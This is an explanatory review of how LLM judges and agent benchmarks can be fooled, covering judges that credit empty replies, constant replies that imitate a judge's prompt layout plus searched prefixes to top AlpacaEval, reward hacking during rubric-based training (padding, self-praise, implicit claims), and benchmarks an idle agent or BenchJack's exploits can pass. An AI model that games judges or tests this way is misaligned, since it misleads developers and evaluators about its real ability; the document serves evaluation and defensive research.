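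Zhao and colleagues suggest that large judges solve the problem themselves and then compare the reference answer with their own solution, ignoring the reply. They occasionally saw Claude Sonnet 4 do this. If they are right, a judge that can't see the question should make fewer of these mistakes, because it has nothing to solve. They tested this by giving Qwen2.5-72B only the reply and the reference answer:

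| Dataset | With the question | Without the question |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 87.6% | 0.0% |
| MATH | 78.7% | 2.8% |
| AIME | 54.0% | 0.0% |
| Multi-subject RLVR | 51.4% | 4.9% |
| NaturalReasoning | 62.3% | 50.1% |

This is good evidence for their explanation in mathematics, where removing the question is also an easy fix. Removing it helped much less on NaturalReasoning, where the questions are open-ended. A judge often needs the question to tell whether two differently worded answers mean the same thing, so Zhao and colleagues advise caution about removing it for non-mathematical tasks, which make up most rubric grading.

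Their explanation probably doesn't cover every judge, because Llama-3-70B accepted 89.1% of the empty replies on AIME, whose problems it would rarely solve.

The reference answer may also mislead a judge. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, a 2026 paper, warns that a judge shown the target value may copy it instead of looking for it in the response.

Zhao and colleagues had the judge reason step by step five times and took the majority verdict, with mixed results. For Qwen2.5-72B, false positives fell from 51.4% to 5.3% on Multi-subject RLVR but rose from 87.6% to 95.5% on GSM8K. For Qwen2.5-7B, they rose from 12.8% to 87.6% on GSM8K but hardly changed on AIME (3.9% to 4.2%). This is what one would expect if the judges were solving the problems themselves, since a small model that reasons step by step can solve school arithmetic but still can't solve most olympiad problems.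 The Llama models mostly improved in mathematics, although Llama-3-70B got worse on GSM8K.

The experiment does not show what voting does without the reasoning, but a short calculation suggests that it can't help much here. If a judge's five verdicts are independent, taking the majority reduces errors the judge makes less than half the time and increases errors it makes more often than that. If the judge accepts a colon 30% of the time on some question, the majority will accept it 16% of the time. If it accepts the colon 90% of the time, the majority will accept it 99% of the time.

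### Newer judges

Zhao and colleagues used GPT-4o and o1 through an early 2025 version of OpenAI's API, along with a Claude model from May 2025. These judges are old by the standards of late 2026, and current models may accept a bare colon at different rates. Checking a particular judge takes a few minutes.

Most of the evidence on newer judges concerns fluent answers with something missing, and judges clearly still give credit to these. GPT-5.4-mini, a much later model than GPT-4o, kept 69.8% of its awards in the deletion test. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) audited a judge trained for rubric grading. The judge graded 95.0% of ordinary responses correctly and accepted only 1.5% of irrelevant ones, but it gave false credit to 11.5% of responses with no final answer, about twice the rate for plausible wrong answers (5.6%). Irrelevant text seems to be easier to catch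 than a missing answer.

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) describes a judge that, when grading a research report, marked a criterion as satisfied because a table row included the market, the study period and the main conclusion. The judge overlooked other fields that the criterion required. In *FrontierFinance* (2026), a benchmark of long financial tasks, a judge with a detailed rubric consistently scored outputs higher than human experts did. Vacuous credit is only one possible cause.

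The most careful evidence on missing content comes from Fox and colleagues, who studied judges that compare a clinical note with the transcript of the consultation. They built 500 pairs of notes, each with a clean note and a copy containing one flaw. They removed a fact from 298 copies and added or altered one in the other 202. They measured how often a judge scored the flawed copy below the clean note, counting ties as half, so guessing gives 0.5.

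Eight versions of a judge scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered facts, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 on removed ones. A judge from a different model family showed the same gap. Fox and colleagues suggest that this is because a judge can point to a false statement in a note but has no text to point to when a fact is missing. Their best judge also did worse when a fragment of the removed statement remained (0.61) than when the whole fact was gone (0.69). This resembles the stent response, in which a remark about regions took the place of a question about location.

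A rubric should help, because it tells the judge what to look for. Fox and colleagues had a model list the facts in the transcript, then had the judge check whether each was in the note. On held-out notes, this raised the score on removed facts to 0.79, against 0.53 to 0.65 for the best ordinary judge. But even their best method was unreliable when it had to judge each note without seeing the clean version. It flagged only 36.9% of the notes with a missing fact, and it wrongly flagged 6.2% of the clean notes.

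More reasoning may also help. The eight versions had no reasoning budget. Another prompt, which told the judge to list the facts and then check them, improved from 0.55 to 0.67 when Fox and colleagues gave the judge a reasoning budget.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveyed 58 studies of errors in automatic graders and found that model judges generally accept too much. But it also cites a reward model that accepted only 2.0% of wrong responses and rejected 39.2% of correct ones. That model would do very well on a test that used only empty replies, because the test would include no correct responses for it to reject.

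### Training judges on truncated answers

Zhao and colleagues fixed their judges by adding answers without substance to the training data. They took 20,000 questions from an existing training set, had GPT-4o-mini answer them step by step, and kept only the first sentence of each answer. A typical first sentence names the quantities to calculate, such as the median donation, but doesn't calculate them. They labelled all 20,000 sentences as wrong, added them to the original 160,000 examples, and trained two models, named Master Reward Models, on the combined data.

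The smaller model, Master-RM-7B, accepted the ten empty replies 0.1% of the time on average and 2.9% of the time in the worst case. None of the ten replies was in its training data.

Most of the improvement, however, came from the original 160,000 examples. Multi-sub RM, which was trained from the same Qwen2.5-7B model on those examples alone, accepted 1.1% of the empty replies, compared with 12.6% for the starting model. Adding the truncated answers lowered the rate only from 1.1% to 0.1%. They made a larger difference in the worst case, where the rate fell from 11.5% to 2.9%.

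A judge that rejected everything would also have no false positives, so Zhao and colleagues checked whether the new judges had become too strict:

| Judge | κ with people | Accuracy on VerifyBench | Accuracy on VerifyBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 89.05% | 80.20% |
| Multi-sub RM | 0.91 | 95.00% | 82.50% |
| Master-RM-7B | 0.90 | 94.45% | 84.40% |

VerifyBench and its harder version test whether judges can recognise correct answers when given a reference answer. Multi-sub RM and Master-RM-7B differ only slightly on them, and neither scores consistently higher. The truncated examples therefore seem to have barely reduced accuracy on ordinary answers.

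The repair requires a judge that the developer can train, and it may fail against replies found by deliberate search. Gupta and Joshi point out that Zhao and colleagues tested their judges only on fixed replies, not as graders in a new training run, and describe a later experiment that did use judges in training. With an unrepaired judge, five of ten runs on MATH collapsed, mostly into empty outputs. Training the judge on the replies it had wrongly accepted prevented these collapses, but a fresh search still found replies that the repaired judges accepted between 8.75% and 31% of the time.

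### Making credit depend on evidence

Fan and Yoon leave the judge as it is but cap the credit for each criterion at the lowest of the three scores described earlier: satisfaction, coverage and support. The stent response should get zero for coverage, because it includes no question about where the patient lives. They also warn the judge in the prompt that being on topic, sounding confident or intending to act is not enough.

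The cap works only if the coverage score is right, and the same judge produces that score. A judge that mistakes a remark about regions for a question about location may make this mistake in all three scores. Fan and Yoon therefore added a check that does not depend on the judge. A small model reads the response and answers multiple-choice questions about facts that the response should contain. For training, they kept only questions that this small model got wrong when it saw no response, so a right answer is likely to depend on the response. This selection method uses the same idea as the hypothesis-only baseline.

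Models trained with the full method did better than models trained with a fixed judge and rubric. Fan and Yoon report gains of 6.0, 6.8 and 20.4 percentage points for three models on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions with known answers. The gains were 2.5 to 3.2 points on HealthBench-Hard and 1.3 to 3.8 points on two dental X-ray benchmarks.

These gains are weak evidence for the cap because the full method also rewrites criteria, adjusts their weights and trains on altered versions of each question. When Fan and Yoon removed only the evidence checks, one model lost 1.22 points on HealthBench-Hard and its counterpart for images lost 2.59 on a dental benchmark. They trained each version once, so some of this could be chance. The comparison also depends on the training method. The gain on PubMedQA over the best of the four alternatives they tried was between 0.2 and 1.8 points, and 0.2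 points is a single answer on a test of 500 questions. Repeating the deletion test with the capped scores would check more directly whether the cap prevents vacuous credit.

Another option is to make the judge quote its evidence. *SoK* (2026), a paper on grading legal exam answers, proposes a design in which a program checks the judge's quotes. A failed check counts as a system error and never lowers the student's score. Requiring quotes should work well against blank answers, which contain nothing to quote. It would not have caught the stent error, because the program can confirm only that a quote is in the answer, and the judge could have quoted the remark about regions word for word. The judge still has to decide whether the quoted sentence meets the criterion.

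### Answers that are rightly short

A correct answer can be very short. If the question is how many four-digit numbers have some property, "432" may be a complete answer. Teaching a judge to penalize short answers would replace the error of crediting missing content with the error of rejecting correct answers.

Training on truncated answers carries this risk, because all 20,000 added examples are single sentences labelled as wrong. The label is automatic, so if GPT-4o-mini solved an easy problem in its first sentence, the judge was trained to reject a correct answer. The agreement figures don't rule this out, because the answers in that comparison came from a model told to show its reasoning, and few of them can have been as short as "432". A developer could test for the problem by submitting each reference answer alone as the reply and checking that the judge accepts all of them, as it should.

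The cap is more likely to penalise a bare answer for lack of support than for brevity. A short answer that states the dose fully covers a criterion about the dose, and Fan and Yoon lower the reward for padded responses. However, a bare answer offers no evidence of its own. Fan and Yoon's prompt lets the judge rely on general medical knowledge in some tasks, but in others only the supplied source counts.

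Taking the lowest of three scores also makes a judge stricter in general. If each score is wrongly low 5% of the time, and these errors are independent, taking the lowest will reduce about 14% of deserved awards. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* describes one such error. An answer explained GitHub's filters for code matching public sources, but Claude Opus 4.7 marked a criterion as violated because the answer did not explicitly call the filter a necessary mitigation measure.

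A rubric can also require too much, and a stricter judge makes this more visible. Fox and colleagues tried a simple method that listed about 62 facts per consultation and flagged any note that did not fully cover them. It flagged 98.7% of the clean notes. The facts were in the transcripts, but a sensible doctor would not have written them all down. A lenient judge hides this problem by giving credit for criteria that a good short answer has no reason to meet. Developers who make a judge stricter may therefore have to shorten the rubric too.

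## What optimisation against a judge finds

A blank reply is one of many texts that contain nothing useful about the task, so its score is only a lower bound on what contentless text can earn. Let S(q, c) be the score of a contentless reply c on question q, and let e be the empty reply. Then

average of S(q, e) ≤ highest average of S(q, c) for one fixed c ≤ average of the highest S(q, c) for each q.

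Three scores measure how much credit a judge gives to replies with no content. The first is the score for blank answers. The second is the best score anyone could get by sending the same contentless reply to every question, and the third is the best score from choosing a contentless reply separately for each question. These scores can differ widely. Zhao and colleagues tried ten fixed replies, and some fooled a given judge on most problems while others fooled it on almost none.

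Estimating the two larger quantities requires searching for replies that the judge rates highly. Researchers have run such searches to show how easily someone could cheat on a benchmark. Training a model on a judge's scores is also such a search, whether or not the developer intends it.

### Constant replies that beat real models

In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) looked for constant replies that would score highly on three popular benchmarks. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the judge compares a system's answers to 805 instructions with GPT-4's answers. Arena-Hard-Auto works similarly with 500 instructions, and MT-bench scores each answer out of ten.

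Their first replies were meant to persuade the judge and contained praise for their own accuracy or requests for a high rating. These replies won less than 1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, which fits the earlier point that a judge can easily detect an empty answer when a real one is next to it.

They then wrote a reply that imitates the layout of the judge's own prompt. A judge receives the instruction, both answers and its grading directions as one text, so a reply that looks like part of the prompt can lead the judge to misidentify what it should compare. Finally, they used an automated search to find a meaningless prefix for the reply. They tuned the prefix on public instructions from another dataset, so a cheater would not need to see the benchmark's questions.

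| Submission | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard-Auto | MT-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive reply | under 1% | – | – |
| Structured reply | 76.8% | 67.2% | 7.75 |
| Structured reply with search | 86.5% | 83.0% | 9.55 |
| Best verified model at the time | 57.5% | 82.6% | 8.96 |

The AlpacaEval figures include a correction for length, which is meant to stop systems from winning with long answers. The correction helped the constant replies because they are short. Without it, their win rates were 59.5% and 76.9%.

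The judge probably misidentified the text it was supposed to grade, rather than mistaking these replies for good answers. The result is therefore weak evidence of how it would grade a poor answer that was not designed to fool it. No ordinary chatbot would produce replies like these by accident, so the result matters mainly for leaderboards, where submitters control the text and may gain from a high rank.

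Agreement with human raters again did not predict how easily a judge could be fooled. Llama-3-70B agreed with them about as often as GPT-4 did (68.8% and 69.2%), but the structured reply won only 0.4% of comparisons when Llama-3-70B was the judge. Zheng, Pang and colleagues suggest that the Llama models are harder to mislead in this way because they follow instructions less well. After a longer search, however, the reply won 95.1%. Resisting one hostile reply, like rejecting a blank one, therefore did not show that the judge would resist others.

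Two defences failed. The first kept the judge's exact prompt secret and published only paraphrases. With the smaller Llama-3-8B as the judge, a reply tuned on paraphrases still had a 92.1% win rate under the original prompt. The second filtered out text to which a language model assigns very low probability. A filter lenient enough to accept all of GPT-4's real answers also accepted the structured reply.

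### Later judges and defences

The main judge in these experiments was a GPT-4 model from November 2023, and it is unclear how the same replies would fare against the judges of late 2026. Later work suggests that the general problem remains. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) tested ten judge models against 15 kinds of attack and found no model family that resisted all of them. Of the eight defences in the study, a simple check by another language model, which screens each response for manipulation before it is judged, offered a better balance between security and usefulness. It requires one extra call. The standard attacks also had limited success against PAI-Judge, a judge in real-world use.

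The wording of the prompt can also change a judge's robustness by up to 40 percentage points, according to the survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026). A developer therefore has to test the exact combination of model and prompt that will do the grading.

### Training as a search

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to a question, a judge scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. If the judge gives undeserved credit to some kind of text, the model may learn to write more of it. The reward then rises without the improvement it is supposed to measure, which is called reward hacking. An extreme case is the training run by Zhao and colleagues that collapsed into a stock phrase.

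Mahmoud and colleagues studied a subtler one. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer medical and science questions, using rubrics from *RubricHub*. In each subject, one run used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another used a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 training steps, a panel of three newer models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the answers to 300 test questions, but its grades did not influence the training.

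They wanted to know how much of what the model was learning was real. For each criterion of each test question, let w be its weight. Let N be 1 if the training judge credits the criterion now but did not do so 25 steps earlier, and 0 otherwise. Let J be 1 if all three panel judges reject it, and 0 otherwise. Then

exploitation rate = sum of (w × N × J) ÷ sum of (w × N).

For example, suppose the training judge starts to credit three criteria worth 5, 3 and 2 points, and the whole panel rejects the first. The exploitation rate is 5/10, or 0.5.

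With the weak judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same rise under the weak judge in medicine, so the problem is not limited to small models.

The formula counts only new credit, so a rate of 65% does not mean that 65% of the model's total score was undeserved. The rate is also a cautious estimate, because a single panel member can prevent a criterion from counting as exploited. The panel can still be wrong. On a separate set of answers graded by medical and science experts, its unanimous rejections matched the experts' "fail" labels with a macro-F1 of about 80 out of 100, a score that averages accuracy measures for passes and fails.

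On those same answers, the weak judge scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science, about four and six points below the stronger judge. A developer could easily have accepted that difference to save money, but it mattered much more once a model trained against the judge.

The model trained with the weak judge improved at first. Its score on 1,000 HealthBench conversations, graded by GPT-4.1, rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of the gain. The model trained with the stronger judge reached 0.319 and ended at 0.316.

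The weak judge's scores kept rising, so they couldn't be used to decide when to stop training. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a check that doesn't need a panel. The model writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and the developer measures how much less probable those answers are under the model when the rubric is removed. The difference shrinks as the model learns to write such answers without the rubric. In every run, this measure gave a stopping point within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's scores.

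### What the judges got wrong

The four runs produced 53,447 cases in which the training judge marked a criterion as newly met and the whole panel disagreed. GPT-5.4 wrote a one-sentence diagnosis of each case, and a smaller model sorted the diagnoses into three types.

| Type of error | Share | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Partial compound | 36.0% | The criterion requires several things, and the answer contains only some of them |
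| Implicit as explicit | 34.6% | The judge infers a claim or reason that the answer never gives |
| Imprecise verification | 29.4% | The answer is on the right topic, or makes a related claim, but not the required one |

The second type is a clear case of vacuous credit. Fan and Yoon's stent response probably belongs to the third.

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the stronger one, but each type of error made up nearly the same share of the total for both judges, and the shares hardly changed during training. The model seems to have found more and more instances of a few ordinary grading mistakes. This is harder to spot by reading a few answers than the bizarre text that won on AlpacaEval.

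Splitting compound criteria into separate ones might prevent many errors of the first type. The grading prompt already included an instruction to reject a criterion if any part was missing, so instructions alone evidently don't prevent these errors. The shares are only approximate. GPT-5.4 was on the panel, so it was explaining disagreements that involved its own verdicts.

### When the judge is right and the rubric is not

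A better judge can't fix a rubric that leaves out something important. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this by comparing the original model with the one trained on medical questions under the stronger judge. The three panel models preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of questions when they applied the rubric, but preferred the original model's answer on 78.4% when they compared the answers without it.

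On a seven-point scale, the judges without a rubric rated the trained model 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness. Its answers had grown from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters.

The rubrics encouraged this. About 90% of their weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, and less than 9% concerned errors or things to avoid. The share of disclaimer criteria that the model met rose from 25.6% to 60.4%. Because such a rubric mainly rewards what a reply contains, a blank reply scores low, but adding more text rarely lowers the score. Giving more weight to faults would discourage padding, but it would also raise the score of a blank reply under a formula that credits avoided faults.

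It is less certain that the trained model was worse. The judges without a rubric had instructions to count false claims and to prefer a short, accurate answer to a long one with several mistakes. Those instructions may explain some of their preference for the original model, and no human raters settled the question. The overall rating also fell by only 0.24 points on HealthBench, whose rubrics give more weight to faults, compared with 1.02 on the training rubrics' questions. The original study is best read as evidence that a rubric can reward long answers far more than a general reader would.

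### Changing the rubric during training

A fixed rubric gives a model the same target at every step. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried removing a random part of the rubric each time. They graded all answers to the same question on the same remaining criteria to keep the comparison fair, and used the full rubric for evaluation.

Randomly dropping half the criteria leaves the average direction of training roughly the same but adds noise. Suppose one answer beats its rivals on a single criterion and another beats them slightly on all ten. When half the criteria are dropped, the first answer loses its whole advantage half the time, while the second always keeps some. Training should therefore reinforce single tricks less reliably than broad improvements. Yang, Guo and colleagues consider this explanation plausible but not established.

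Qwen3 models of three sizes were trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge that costs about 20 times as much, graded their answers to questions from other benchmarks, HealthBench-Hard for the medical models and ResearchQA for the science models. The table gives the stronger judge's scores. The middle three columns are averages over steps 400 to 600, and the last is the highest score at any checkpoint of the run without dropout.

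| Subject and model size | No dropout | 30% dropped | 50% dropped | Best checkpoint, no dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, 8B | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 31.2 |
| Medicine, 4B | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 27.9 |
| Medicine, 1.7B | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 19.8 |
| Science, 8B | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 | 67.5 |
| Science, 4B | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 | 63.2 |
| Science, 1.7B | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 | 50.3 |

Dropout helped most in science, where the largest model gained up to seven points. The medical gains are small enough to be due to chance. The experimenters ran the 4B medical model with 50% dropout twice, and one of those runs scored 23.1, slightly below the run without dropout. Nearly every other figure comes from a single run.

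Stopping early appears to be a simpler remedy than dropout. In every row, the best checkpoint without dropout (last column) scored higher than the late averages with it. Picking the highest of many checkpoints exaggerates the difference a little, but in science the difference is ten points or more. A developer who can occasionally check with a stronger judge would do better to stop early. Dropout is more useful for someone who can't make that check or who has to keep training for other reasons.

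The runs without dropout also produced nearly contentless text. Late in training, many answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every science answer ran to the length limit. Ordinary training had moved towards contentless replies that GPT-4o-mini would accept, although no one had searched for them.

Rubrics often repeat a requirement in different words, which weakens dropout. If three criteria ask for the same thing and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three disappear only one time in eight. Dropping them as a block removes the requirement half the time. Dropping criteria as a block raised the stronger judge's scores by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points, but the largest gain comes from the 4B medical runs, where ordinary dropout scored 1.1 points higher in an earlier pair of runs.

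### Repairing the rubric before training

In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) search for exploitable gaps in a rubric before any training. One model writes an answer that passes every criterion but fails the task. A second, which can't see the rubric, confirms that the failure is serious. A third revises the rubric so that the answer no longer passes, and the cycle repeats up to seven times. In one example, an answer names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The original rubric checks only the name of the city, so the answer gets full marks.

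Rubric quality was measured by how often each rubric gave the better of two answers the higher score. Average accuracy over nine test sets rose from 70.1% for the first drafts to 77.1% after repair, compared with 74.0% for the best alternative method. It reached only 71.7% when the attacking model described possible flaws instead of writing out a bad answer. The number of criteria hardly changed, so the improvement came from better criteria rather than longer rubrics.

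Models trained on the repaired rubrics also scored best in 13 of 15 comparisons on general benchmarks. This is only indirect evidence of less reward hacking, because Yang, Zhang and colleagues did not measure undeserved credit during training, and a language model graded those benchmarks too. By default, the same model fills every role in the repair process, so a flaw it can't detect will probably remain.

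### Which shortcuts training finds first

In ordinary training, a judge may have many biases at once, and it is hard to say which one a model has exploited. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) therefore added known biases to a judge. One judge scored each answer against the rubric as usual, and another added 0.5 to the reward if the answer had a chosen feature. The features were particular words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a particular format. They trained Qwen3-4B with each of the four biases on two tasks, instruction-following (the VerInstruct dataset) and HealthBench.

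Six of the eight runs ended in reward hacking. The experimenters dated its start to the step at which the biased reward had diverged from the ordinary one and the feature had also become common among high-scoring answers.

| Task | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Start of hacking (step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 0.86 | 301 |
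| HealthBench | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| HealthBench | Blessing phrases | 1.02 | 68 |
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |

The odds ratio comes from the first 60 steps, before any hacking. A value above 1 means that the feature was more common in successful answers than in unsuccessful ones. Features with higher ratios generally took over sooner, probably because training reinforces a feature along with the good answers that contain it, which gives the model more chances to get the bonus. There were only six runs, but the pattern also held when the experimenters changed the size of the bonus.

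If this is right, the first shortcuts to appear will tend to resemble good work. A blank reply rarely accompanies success, so a model may take a long time to discover that a judge accepts it, if it ever does. Whether a judge accepts blank replies is therefore a poor guide to what training will exploit first.

Once a model had found a shortcut, its use of that shortcut usually spread quickly. The format bias was the exception, probably because the format was hard to produce. When asked directly for the format, the untrained model produced it only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

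Training without an added bias raised the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. With the bias towards self-praise, the score fell to 36.1. With the biases towards particular words and blessing phrases, it rose only to 44.4 and 43.2 respectively. These figures don't predict the damage in an ordinary run, because a natural bias may be weaker than a bonus of 0.5 and harder to isolate.

Reward hacking is often easier to see in training logs as a change in style than as a fault in one answer. An AI agent that compared early and late answers, without access to the separate rewards, found all six cases of hacking. Simpler monitors that examined each step on its own missed three.

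### The accidental floor and the adversarial ceiling

The accidental floor is the score a system can get by doing nothing, without trying to influence the judge. The adversarial ceiling is the highest score that someone could get without the ability under test by searching for whatever the judge rewards. For constant replies on AlpacaEval 2.0, the floor was less than 1% and the ceiling was at least 86.5%.

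The win rate a search finds is only a lower bound on what is possible, because the search may miss the best reply. When Zheng, Pang and colleagues let the search use the benchmark's own instructions, the win rate with Llama-3-8B as the judge rose from 95.4% to 99.8%. A failed search is therefore weak evidence that no reply would score highly, especially if the search was short.

The floor is usually more relevant for comparing models that have never trained against the judge or anything like it. Such models may leave things out or give up, but they have had no chance to learn the judge's weaknesses. Subtracting the ceiling from their scores would make no sense. The best verified model on AlpacaEval 2.0, with a win rate of 57.5%, would get a negative score even though it answered the questions and the constant reply did not.

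The ceiling matters for a public leaderboard because participants have a reason to look for it. The organiser can partly protect the ranking by reading some submissions. A constant reply is obvious to anyone who reads two replies from the same submission, though a determined cheater could disguise it.

The ceiling also matters when a developer uses the scores for training, or to select the best of many answers or model versions. How close the model gets to the ceiling depends on the amount of optimisation. Choosing between two finished models involves very little, while training on thousands of graded answers over hundreds of steps involves a great deal. A test with blank replies before training can't show what the model will learn later, so the developer needs repeated checks with a different judge, and preferably some human grading.

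Many evaluations fall between these cases, because developers often train on rubrics and then report results on a similar benchmark. In the 8B medical run without dropout, the model's score on HealthBench-Hard reached 72% with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, but was about 28% when Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the same answers. Even if GPT-4o-mini gave every blank reply a zero, a reader who saw only the 72% would badly overestimate the model.

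## Agent tasks that can be passed by doing nothing

In agent benchmarks, the task itself can reward inaction, even if the grader checks the outcome perfectly.

### Requests that an agent should deny

The best-known case is τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark mentioned earlier. A simulated customer talks to an agent that can look up and change records in an airline's or shop's database. After the conversation, a program compares the final database with the one a correct agent would have left. For some tasks, it also searches the agent's messages for required text, such as a number.

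In one task, a customer asks for a refund on a non-refundable ticket. The agent should look up the ticket and decline, which leaves the database unchanged. This task has no required text, so an agent can pass by stopping immediately, even though the customer gets no reply.

Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that does nothing passes 6% of the retail tasks and, as mentioned earlier, 38% of the airline tasks. An agent built on GPT-4o passes fewer of the airline tasks, 35%. The top entry on *TAU-bench Airline*, a Princeton leaderboard, is o4-mini High, a model from April 2025. It scores 56%, only 18 points more than the agent that does nothing.

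τ-bench also uses a measure of reliability, pass^k, which is the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task. An idle agent does the same thing every time, so it scores 38% for any k. An ordinary agent's score usually falls as k rises, so the idle agent looks even better on reliability than on a single attempt.

Zhu and colleagues also tested a "spamming" agent, which outputs all the data it can find. It passes 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the retail tasks. The extra passes come from tasks that require certain text in the agent's messages. An agent that outputs nothing fails these tasks, but the spamming agent can pass them when the text is in the database, because the program checks only whether the text appears somewhere in the messages.

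This grading doesn't use a language model, so a better judge would not help. A rubric containing only prohibitions has the same fault. If a developer replaced the database check with "does not issue a refund" and "leaves the booking unchanged", the idle agent would get full marks. The developer needs criteria that an agent can meet only by acting, such as looking up the ticket and telling the customer why it doesn't qualify for a refund.

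WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, has a similar fault and does use a judge. Some of its questions have no answer, so the reference answer is "N/A", and the judge accepts an empty reply as a match. On these questions, an agent that does nothing gets the same mark as one that searched the site and correctly concluded that the answer wasn't there. It passes 4.4% of the benchmark's tasks this way.

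### Whether later versions fixed the fault

The successor, *τ²-Bench* (2025), kept the airline and retail settings. According to *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026), an agent must pass two rule-based checks there, one of which tests whether it told the customer all the essential information, such as the details of a policy. An idle agent fails this check on any task that lists such information. However, some tasks might require none. UKGovernmentBEIS, a UK government software account, states in the documentation for its own version only that an airline task "may" require the agent to relay information.

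Other revisions dealt with different faults. *SABER* (2025) introduces τ-Bench Verified, which corrects contradictory booking policies and vague instructions, such as to pay with "the credit card" when the customer has several. A Princeton subset, *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, keeps 26 of the 50 airline tasks and drops those with problems such as wrong answer keys. systems-analysis.ru's *Τ bench* reports that the maintainers released corrected task sets as τ³-bench in March 2026 and marked the original repository as outdated.

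Correcting answer keys doesn't necessarily remove the tasks that an idle agent passes. An idle agent passed 19 of the 50 airline tasks. The Princeton subset drops 24 tasks, and the 26 that remain could include none of those 19 or all of them, so an idle agent could score anywhere from 0% to 73%. It is unclear how many tasks an idle agent still passes in the current versions. Running one on them would answer this and take little compute.

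### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Zhu and colleagues found these faults while developing the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. They collected 17 agent benchmarks that leading AI companies used or that had won academic awards. They based the checklist on good practice in those benchmarks, problems other researchers had reported, and their own experience building benchmarks. The checklist covers task validity, outcome validity and reporting.

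Ten open-source benchmarks each received one point for every checklist item they satisfied. The companion website, *Establishing Best Practices for Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, gives the results as percentages of the applicable items.

| Benchmark | Type of task | Outcome validity | Task validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLE-bench | Machine learning | 100 | 90 |
| CyBench | Cybersecurity | 100 | 100 |
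| GAIA | General assistance | 100 | 60 |
| τ-bench | Customer service | 50 | 100 |
| OSWorld | Desktop computing | 66.7 | 80 |
| SWE-Lancer | Software | 50 | 80 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software | 50 | 100 |
| BIRD | Database queries | 50 | 60 |
| WebArena | Websites | 50 | 40 |
| KernelBench | Code for graphics chips | 0 | 80 |

Seven of the ten fall short on outcome validity and seven on task validity. All ten have gaps in their reporting.

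Zhu and colleagues oddly give τ-bench full marks for task validity, even though it is their main example of a failure of task validity. They count the fault under outcome validity instead, where two items require the expected answer or database state to be too complex to reach by guessing or trivial changes. Either classification is defensible. If the task was to leave the ticket alone, the fault is one of task validity, because the idle agent did the task without the ability under test. But if the task was to serve the customer, the agent failed and the grader was wrong to pass it, which is a fault of outcome validity. A reader who looks only at the task validity column would miss the problem.

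Another item is whether developers report the score of a trivial agent, such as one that does nothing. Only GAIA got this point, for reporting a search engine's results. To show good practice, Zhu and colleagues wrote a report for BIRD, in which a do-nothing agent scores 0%.

The checklist also asks for an oracle solver, a program that completes every task automatically, for example by submitting a known solution. Six of the ten benchmarks had one, including τ-bench. An oracle solver fails when a task is impossible or the grader rejects correct work, so it can't reveal τ-bench's fault. Developers also need to test an idle agent, because its success shows that the task or the grader is too lenient.

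Pilot runs can also expose shortcuts. In CVE-Bench, a benchmark of attacks on web applications, Zhu and colleagues noticed that agents always passed one type of attack. The agents were supposed to make the application contact a forbidden server, but they could pass by contacting it themselves. Success rates fell by 10% after the developers blocked this shortcut.

### The BenchJack audit

In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) automated the search for such faults. Their system, BenchJack, uses a coding agent to read a benchmark's code, list its flaws and write an exploit that scores as high as possible without doing the tasks. The exploit must run through the benchmark's official entry point and use only the information and actions available to a model in a real run.

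They audited ten benchmarks, four of which Zhu and colleagues had also assessed, and found 219 flaws. The exploits got near-perfect scores on every benchmark except AgentBench, where the exploit covered less than 90% of the tasks. Most flaws affected either a single task or the whole benchmark. One flaw that affects the whole benchmark can be enough for a perfect score, so the number of flaws matters less than how many tasks each one affects.

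A second coding agent then patched each benchmark. The patches stopped almost all the original exploits, but BenchJack often found new ones. The share of exploitable tasks fell by more than half on only four benchmarks. Patching worked poorly where the agent and the grader shared an environment, because the developers would have to redesign the benchmark to separate them.

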